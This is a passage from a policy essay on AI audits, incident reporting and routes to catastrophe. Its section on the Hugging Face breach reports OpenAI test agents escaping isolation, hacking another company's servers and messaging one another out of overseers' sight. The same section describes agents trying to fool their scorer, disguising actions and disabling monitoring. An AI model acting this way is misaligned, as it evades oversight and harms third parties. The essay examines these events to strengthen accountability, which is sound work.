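The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that nobody had released the full text of Trahan's revisions. Those revisions would also let stronger state laws survive, while the July version would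 stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk audit duties on developers.

If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a stricter version may have better prospects. The industry is not uniformly opposed. OpenAI supports the bill's audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

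### When the audited company pays

The FRONTIER Act forbids a large developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it lets the developer pay the auditor. An auditor who owns no shares in a company can still want to keep it as a client. Very few companies meet the bill's highest thresholds, and an auditor with three of them as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose a third of its income if one left.

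Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl describes how banks went to a more obliging competitor when an agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating. The agencies had government approval, but an agency that refused the business would lose market share at once, while any penalty for an overly generous rating was years away and unlikely to threaten its survival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

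Accountants have had similar conflicts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts, and Andersen's clients left the firm. Scholl doubts that a damaged reputation will usually hurt auditors this much, because governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms when the market has so few. He points out that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000 in that case.

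AI auditing could turn out worse than fire inspection, because its buyers may have less reason to want strict checks. Buyers of a building usually want strict fire inspections because a fire could kill them. Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer a lightly checked product with better features, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and a public overseer

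One way to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor is to have somebody else assign the auditor. Suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate and each of five auditors has a 30% chance of missing this. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is an 83% chance that at least one would approve the safeguards (1 − 0.7⁵), and a company that can sound out all five before hiring one will often find an auditor who would. If the auditor is assigned at random, the chance of approval is 30%.

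Good evidence for this comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

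The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment achieved by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, and they are harder to copy. An overseer can repeat a refusal test much as a technician can remeasure a chimney, but can't check a verifier's judgement that the chance of catastrophe is low. The overseer could instead plant faults, for instance by having a company switch off part of a monitoring system without telling the auditors, and see whether they notice. This would test how thorough they are, but would reveal little about dangers that neither the auditors nor the overseer had thought of.

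Even without random assignment, every developer could pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, into a fund that a public body uses to hire auditors. Auditors would then depend on the public body instead of the developers, and politicians can put pressure on that body. The trade seems worthwhile where the government wants to know the truth, but President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and, the Associated Press reports, has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

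Donations avoid both kinds of payment, at least partly. AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI to promote audits, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, whose business may benefit if audits become common, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or firms that rely on AI. An insurer wants an accurate audit because it pays for mistakes, but it pays only up to the limit of the policy, and a disaster that kills a billion people would cost it no more than one that bankrupts it.

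In their proposal for frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for an auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They want an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms' work and can punish them. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed. It doesn't choose all of those audits at random, so the overall rate may be lower. Companies still pay their auditors, but without the inspections few people would have known that so much of the work was deficient.

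An overseer for AI would need a standard to inspect against, and AI changes faster than accounting does. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards go out of date quickly and that publishing many inconsistent ones does harm. It proposes a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods and extends them to how a company builds its systems, including its safety culture, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Such a board could have changed New York's metrics without waiting for the city to amend its law.

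### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could employ the auditors themselves, but supporters of private verification think they would do it badly because they pay less than AI companies and change their methods slowly. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments instead decide what outcomes they want and license private organisations to achieve them. These organisations would compete for clients, which should encourage them to invent better and cheaper tests, and could lose their licences if they failed to deliver the required outcomes. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that it would also keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI companies.

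Scholl thinks the model is fatally flawed. Vaccines are safe, he points out, but the facts haven't kept them out of politics. He also sees a dilemma in how verifiers get work. If developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers will compete on speed and cost while meeting the lowest standard the government allows. If the government assigns verifiers at random, they have no clients to win, and the competition that was supposed to improve the tests disappears.

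The Indian experiment suggests a way out of at least part of this dilemma. Its auditors did not have to win clients, and they could earn more by being accurate. A regulator could likewise assign more work to verifiers who find more planted faults. Verifiers would then compete on how well they find problems, though only the kinds the regulator knows how to plant.

The FRONTIER Act also differs from the scheme Scholl attacks, in which developers volunteer for verification and receive some protection from lawsuits. The bill makes verification compulsory for the largest companies. A verifier loses its licence if the models it verified fall short of the standard, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives a verifier that suspects a serious fault a strong reason to put it in writing, whereas the rating agencies had no comparable reason to record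 their doubts.

But the threat only works if somebody discovers the mistake. Suppose a verifier approves a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without one, and the verifier would look competent throughout. Mortgage borrowers, by contrast, defaulted in large numbers within a few years. For rare disasters, the regulator would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, which requires much of the expertise the government hoped to buy from them. The bill also has each developer hire its own verifier, so it doesn't answer Scholl's main objection.

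### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor with secure funding and a strong standard still depends on what employees tell her. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

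According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its models' design. Its investigators suspected the researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the agents' logs. The investigators asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

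Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had discussed with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and says OpenAI had authorised this. Wang says OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for her work and had asked the company to remove. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

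OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, says that according to OpenAI, all three had violated its policies more than once and the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. The company told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

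Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence. Its silence about the details is also weak evidence, because a company with good grounds for a dismissal may have legal reasons not to publish them. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of its programme of embedded evaluators, but it announced the programme in November.

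The firings affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers had asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help, but if the company both writes them and investigates breaches, an employee has to trust the company being audited to judge whether she told the auditor too much.

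A law could take that judgement away from the company by protecting what employees tell an accredited auditor. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

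## Learning from incidents before a catastrophe

Employees are often the first to notice that a system has failed, but others who face the same risk learn from the failure only if somebody reports it, investigates the cause, shares the findings with them and makes sure they correct the problem. Suppose a recruiter notices and reports that the city's hiring program rejects everyone who has taken parental leave. That report can protect applicants in many places if the vendor traces the fault to its training data, warns its other customers and retrains the program, but the fault will persist elsewhere if the vendor quietly repairs only the city's copy.

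Incidents also allow a forum, in Bovens's sense, to ask specific questions. A regulator investigating a particular event can demand the logs and find out who decided what, which makes it harder for a company to reply with general assurances.

### Databases and flaw reports

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, gives developers a shared record of past failures. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group the news reports about each event. The database defines incidents to include near misses, but near misses inside a company seldom reach the news, so most cases in the database are harms that outsiders noticed. News reports also rarely contain the technical records an investigator would need to find the cause.

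Researchers can report a flaw before it harms anyone. Software security has a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI needs its own version. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

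The procedure partly suits dangerous capabilities. A researcher who finds a way past a filter on biological questions has good reason to tell every developer and nobody else. But developers can't always repair a model the way a software company patches a bug, so publishing the method might never be safe. Outsiders also can't report flaws in models they have no access to.

### Protecting people who report

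In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The American aviation regulator then set up a national scheme for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and doesn't need the airline's permission.

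AI has no protected reporting system on the scale of aviation's. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes protected reporting in aviation and medicine as a way to let individuals raise hazards safely and ensure that their reports have consequences for the organisation. People at frontier AI companies would be harder to protect. A pilot's report is one among thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of an unreleased model might identify the company and even the team. A neutral body could still keep the report confidential and warn other developers in general terms.

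### Disasters that people saw coming

Kroll and colleagues argue that people often mistake technological disasters for freak accidents when somebody knew about the danger and the organisation did not act. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in temperatures below those its rockets were designed for. An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

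In these cases, people had detected the danger, and the failure came later. Organisations can also get used to a fault that has done no visible damage, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" in her study of *Challenger*. Kroll and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument each time.

Their examples all ended badly, so they can't show how often people ignore a warning and nothing happens. A company that stopped work at every anomaly might never finish anything, which is a reason to specify which concerns stop work rather than leave the decision to whoever is on call.

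Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of AI as an existential risk because they think it distracts from how real systems fail. Their lessons about organisations could still apply to worse failures than they have in mind, if people have a chance to learn them before those failures happen.

### When the worst failure comes first

Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, but Bostrom objected that an extinction would leave nobody to investigate. The usual reply is that smaller failures can have the same causes. In September 1977, for instance, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at only 9% power and escaped damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island had not received them when much the same thing happened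 there eighteen months later.

The amount of warning we can expect before a disaster depends on how it comes about. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail during the same operation, and each fails independently one time in ten. All four fail in one operation in 10,000. Exactly three fail in 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.36% of operations. If we count these as near misses, there are on average 36 for every catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe before any near miss is about 3%.

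If a single flaw also disables all four safeguards together in one operation in 1,000, near misses are about as common as before, but there are only about three for every catastrophe, and the chance that a catastrophe comes before any near miss is about 23%. The reply to Bostrom is therefore strong for disasters that require several separate failures, but much weaker for those with one common cause.

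### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks in an environment meant to isolate them. Some of the agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

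There had been signs for two months. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. Late that month an internal team saw an agent doing this and also noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity disabled the service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it.

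OpenAI repaired the service and privately told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had exploited, as coordinated disclosure requires. No equally well-established procedure existed for reporting what the agents had done. The company's incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the messages were. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again by the next day.

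Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about agents attacking its internal systems. Its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched findings from its own investigation.

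OpenAI called the breach an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is close to the view of disasters that Kroll and colleagues criticise, and the events of May and June are evidence against it. If any unauthorised internet access had automatically stopped the test, on-call staff would not have had to decide whether to stop it. That decision is harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, and staff may deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless.

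Some of the causes could plausibly contribute to a worse incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a reward for completing the task. The tests also lacked the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran that review on some of the records, the review flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

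### Six days on site

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI for an agreed two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

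METR and OpenAI differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI described them as looking for solutions to their test problems. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, because many had decided that their problems were impossible. This difference affects which fixes would work. Storing the answers more securely would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer, while removing impossible problems might help in either case.

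The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They could not read every record, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described an act of deception so charitably that METR called its account misleading. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as complaining that such output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR found no case of the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

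The evidence was also less secure than a flight recorder's data. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had disguised. METR found only small and obvious experiments, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Even so, the main findings seem fairly solid, because the investigators could compare the messages with the records of the agents that wrote them.

They could not examine the subjects that matter more for preventing a repeat. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned corrections and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

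METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It took no payment, but it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stood by its conclusions. Air accident investigators have less need to worry about this because they don't need an invitation to investigate a crash.

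### A duty to report, and a lawsuit

It isn't clear that any AI law required OpenAI to report the breach. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The model behind about 95% of the agents was for internal research only. California's SB 53 also requires reporting, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. Both laws were written mainly with accidents in mind, but failures that hurt nobody are often the most useful for preventing a catastrophe.

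On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled its investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has cooperated with the state. No court has ruled on the claims.

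According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If that figure is right, though, outsiders could have learned from at most about a third of the cases.

The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from unlawful conduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties could reach $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits that METR's investigators used in six days. Other ways of counting violations could produce much larger sums, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

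A suit based partly on a company's own disclosures could lead other companies to disclose less. The aviation scheme avoids some of this risk by keeping confidential reports separate from enforcement, though its protection is for pilots who report and doesn't cover airlines that conceal incidents. California also accuses OpenAI of concealment, so a victory for the state could deter companies from hiding incidents. The worst outcome for learning would be a settlement that penalised OpenAI for the incidents it had admitted and left the details of the other 50 or so private.

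### Which catastrophes leave warnings

The breach was visible because the agents made many attempts, some of them disruptive, and the damage was limited. Catastrophes that depend on poor isolation, unheeded alerts or badly designed training should often be preceded by similar signs, because those faults also cause trouble in everyday work. Better detection alone doesn't fix these faults. The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its test environment. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

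Other catastrophes could arrive with little notice. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen can practise in private. The company that runs the model might find the attempts in its records of refused requests. But if the person runs a copy on her own computer, the company has no such records, and the first sign anyone else sees could be an outbreak.

Failures that many copies of a model share may also give less warning. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. This resembles the flaw that disables four safeguards at once. If a future model were disposed to do something far more harmful in rare circumstances, nearly all of its copies might behave normally until those circumstances arose and then do it.

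Concealment by AI agents is a harder problem still. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, because other incidents have followed. But according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents could do this reliably, the number of recorded incidents might fall while the danger grew.

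## Catastrophes that build up from ordinary harms

A catastrophe could also build up from harms that people notice and report but treat as separate problems. Most writing on existential risk from AI has described something more sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this usual picture the *decisive* hypothesis and argues that researchers should take the *accumulative* hypothesis just as seriously.

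### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Under the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In the standard example, somebody tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

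Her argument borrows from systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another. AI systems cause local disturbances, such as a trading error or a wave of fake news, which spread through the connections between markets, governments and armed forces. Some grow as they spread, because one system's mistakes become another's inputs or a reaction makes the original problem worse. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can cause a large, sudden change.

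Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

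The scenario shows that this route is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Its trigger, an attack on power grids across three continents, is also far from ordinary and would easily pass California's $1 billion damage threshold by itself. The accumulated harms therefore mainly determine how far a disaster spreads.

It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can travel, but it didn't show that the world can't recover from one. Her argument is more convincing for catastrophic risk in general, which she also allows for, than for existential risk.

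### Losing influence while the economy grows

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human work. Workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

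If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

Fixing the problem in one area might also make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People could then afford to live, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable to afford food or land. This could happen even if no AI system intended it and each did exactly what its owner asked.

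| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One extremely powerful AI system | Many AI systems that cause separate harms | Many AI systems that replace people |
| What completes it | That system's actions | A shock that weakened institutions can't absorb | No particular event |
| What people might see beforehand | Perhaps very little | Fraud, discrimination, unemployment, lost trust | Economic growth, with fewer decisions and less income in human hands |

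*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats both slow routes as one kind of risk, in which many AI systems interact and no single event defines the outcome. It concludes that much of managing this risk would have to happen downstream of the developers, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs.

### Where the existing tools fit

The fairness and accountability tools fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe better than an engineered pandemic. The harms that make it up include discrimination, privacy breaches and manipulation, all of which are already happening. Researchers can count many of them and consult the people affected, and courts can sometimes award compensation, so most of the assumptions behind the tools roughly hold. Testing for bias is also worthwhile even if the accumulative hypothesis is wrong.

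Gradual disempowerment is harder to detect with these tools because a step towards it may harm nobody in particular. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a model that is cheaper and treats applicants more fairly. The change would improve the results of a bias audit. An impact assessment might cover the officers' jobs, but it would probably not record that one more kind of decision no longer depended on people.

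Fairness and accountability tools usually examine one system at a time. This is a serious weakness even for the kind of catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, because she is worried about how the harms from many systems combine.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. Each employer uses a program that wrongly rejects 10% of applicants of each sex and ethnic group, so all ten programs have an impact ratio of 1.0 and pass their bias audits.

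If the programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so almost certainly everyone gets past at least one. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same 100,000 people. Either way, there are a million wrongful rejections in total, and no employer can tell the two situations apart from its own audit.

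An auditor could tell whether employers' errors are unrelated or correlated by comparing results across employers. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, about 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If the auditor finds that the figure is 8%, the errors are strongly correlated. But she needs both employers' results for the same people, and the impact ratios that New York City requires don't measure this overlap.

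Independent human review would greatly reduce this harm. If a recruiter at each employer catches half of the program's wrongful rejections, and the recruiters judge independently, the chance of being wrongly rejected everywhere falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, which is roughly 100 people instead of 100,000. The benefit disappears if recruiters simply accept the program's ranking.

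Using different models isn't always better, though. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 2% of applicants, it would exclude 20,000 people from all ten employers, but it would make a fifth as many mistakes overall as ten separate models with 10% error rates. A regulator who counted only the people every employer wrongly rejected might push employers towards less accurate models.

Correlated failure comes closer to Kasirzadeh's concern when the institutions depend on one another, as banks do. Suppose a country's financial system can survive the failure of two of its ten large banks but not three. Each bank's risk model has a 1% chance per year of missing a danger that ruins the bank. If the models fail independently, the chance that three or more banks fail in a year is about one in 8,800. If the banks share a model that fails for all of them at once, the chance is one in 100, almost 90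 times as high.

In both cases, each bank's auditor would correctly report a 1% risk. A banking crisis is far less severe than mass death, but it would leave a country with less money and less trust for dealing with later crises.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, provide a framework for finding what such audits miss. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, divide evaluation into three layers:

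- *Capability* covers what an AI system and its technical parts do, such as how often a model makes false statements.
- *Human interaction* covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe those statements.
- *Systemic impact* covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as whether people lose trust in the news.

For the ten employers, a capability test would find the model's 10% error rate, and a study of human interaction would show whether recruiters correct its mistakes. Only an evaluation of systemic impact would show the overlap between employers, and Weidinger and colleagues place the risks of "algorithmic monocultures" at that level.

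The framework also applies to more sudden catastrophes. Written biology tests measure capability. The laboratory trial with 153 novices studied human interaction, and its result was much less alarming than the test results. To assess systemic impact, Weidinger and colleagues suggest modelling how a new biological hazard might be distributed.

They reviewed the evaluations available up to October 2023 and found that most of those for social and ethical harms tested capability, while few examined the other two layers. The balance may have changed since then, but it has lasting causes. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release without outside help. Systemic effects may appear only after many people are using a system, and they are hard to separate from other changes in the economy. No single developer could measure the overlap between ten employers if some of them used a rival's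 model.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest pilot studies, staged releases, impact assessments and simulations for the systemic layer. A staged release could reveal a shared fault while only two of the ten employers were using the model. It would be less useful for harms that take years to build up.

### Faults between the parts

Failures can also combine inside a single service. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health. When an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the combined messages as a crisis, the company's server supplies a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. As a result, a passing complaint becomes a high-priority case with a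 formal report.

Every part of this chain might pass its own test. An auditor who examined only the language model would not see the database, and one who examined the finished chatbot might see the report without learning what caused it. Different organisations may also control the parts, so perhaps nobody can see the whole chain.

Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes from one part to the next. Their example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Tracing one chain would explain the false crisis, but an auditor would have to compare many companies to discover that they all relied on the same faulty classifier.

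### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers who work on aircraft and other dangerous technology have long studied accidents in which no part breaks. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies their approach, known as system safety, to AI. He relies mainly on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, rules and surroundings, so a reliable component isn't enough to make the system safe.

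Dobbe gives the example of a facial recognition program that works perfectly but is dangerous because somebody uses it to persecute a minority. A weather model, by contrast, can be wrong without making flying unsafe, because pilots get updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Raji and Dobbe had made a similar argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which examined real AI failures and concluded that explaining them required looking at social as well as technical factors.

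Leveson's method of hazard analysis, system-theoretic process analysis, treats an accident as a failure of control. For the ten employers, an analyst would go through these steps:

1. Choose the loss to prevent and the situation that leads to it. Here, qualified people can't find work because every employer repeats the same mistake.
2. Map who controls what and what information they receive. The vendor updates the model, employers set the cut-off score, and a regulator reads each employer's audit.
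3. Look for control actions that could be dangerous if somebody took them, left them out, mistimed them or stopped them too soon. The vendor might update the model for all ten employers at once, for example, or the regulator might never compare their results.
4. Work out why this could happen and how to prevent it. Employers may not know which applicants the others rejected, so the regulator could require them to share this information securely. The vendor could also update one employer's model at a time.

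This analysis can uncover a correlated failure that ten separate audits would miss. Unlike probabilistic risk assessment, it doesn't estimate how likely the failure is. It works best when somebody has the authority to fix what the analyst finds. An airliner's manufacturer and regulator have that authority, but nobody controls the world economy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments would also face growing pressure to put other goals ahead of people's interests, so an analyst couldn't assume they would want to use their controls well.

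Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate that declares a model safe for every purpose. But testing the model alone still has some value, because if skilled testers fail to draw out a dangerous capability, that is some reassurance in almost any setting.

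### Measuring a long chain of causes

A sceptic might accept all this and still doubt that anyone can trace a path from biased hiring to the collapse of civilisation. Suppose the path has five steps, and experts estimate the chance of each step, given the earlier ones, at between 10% and 50%. The chance of the whole sequence is then between one in 100,000 and one in 32. A range that wide is little use for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

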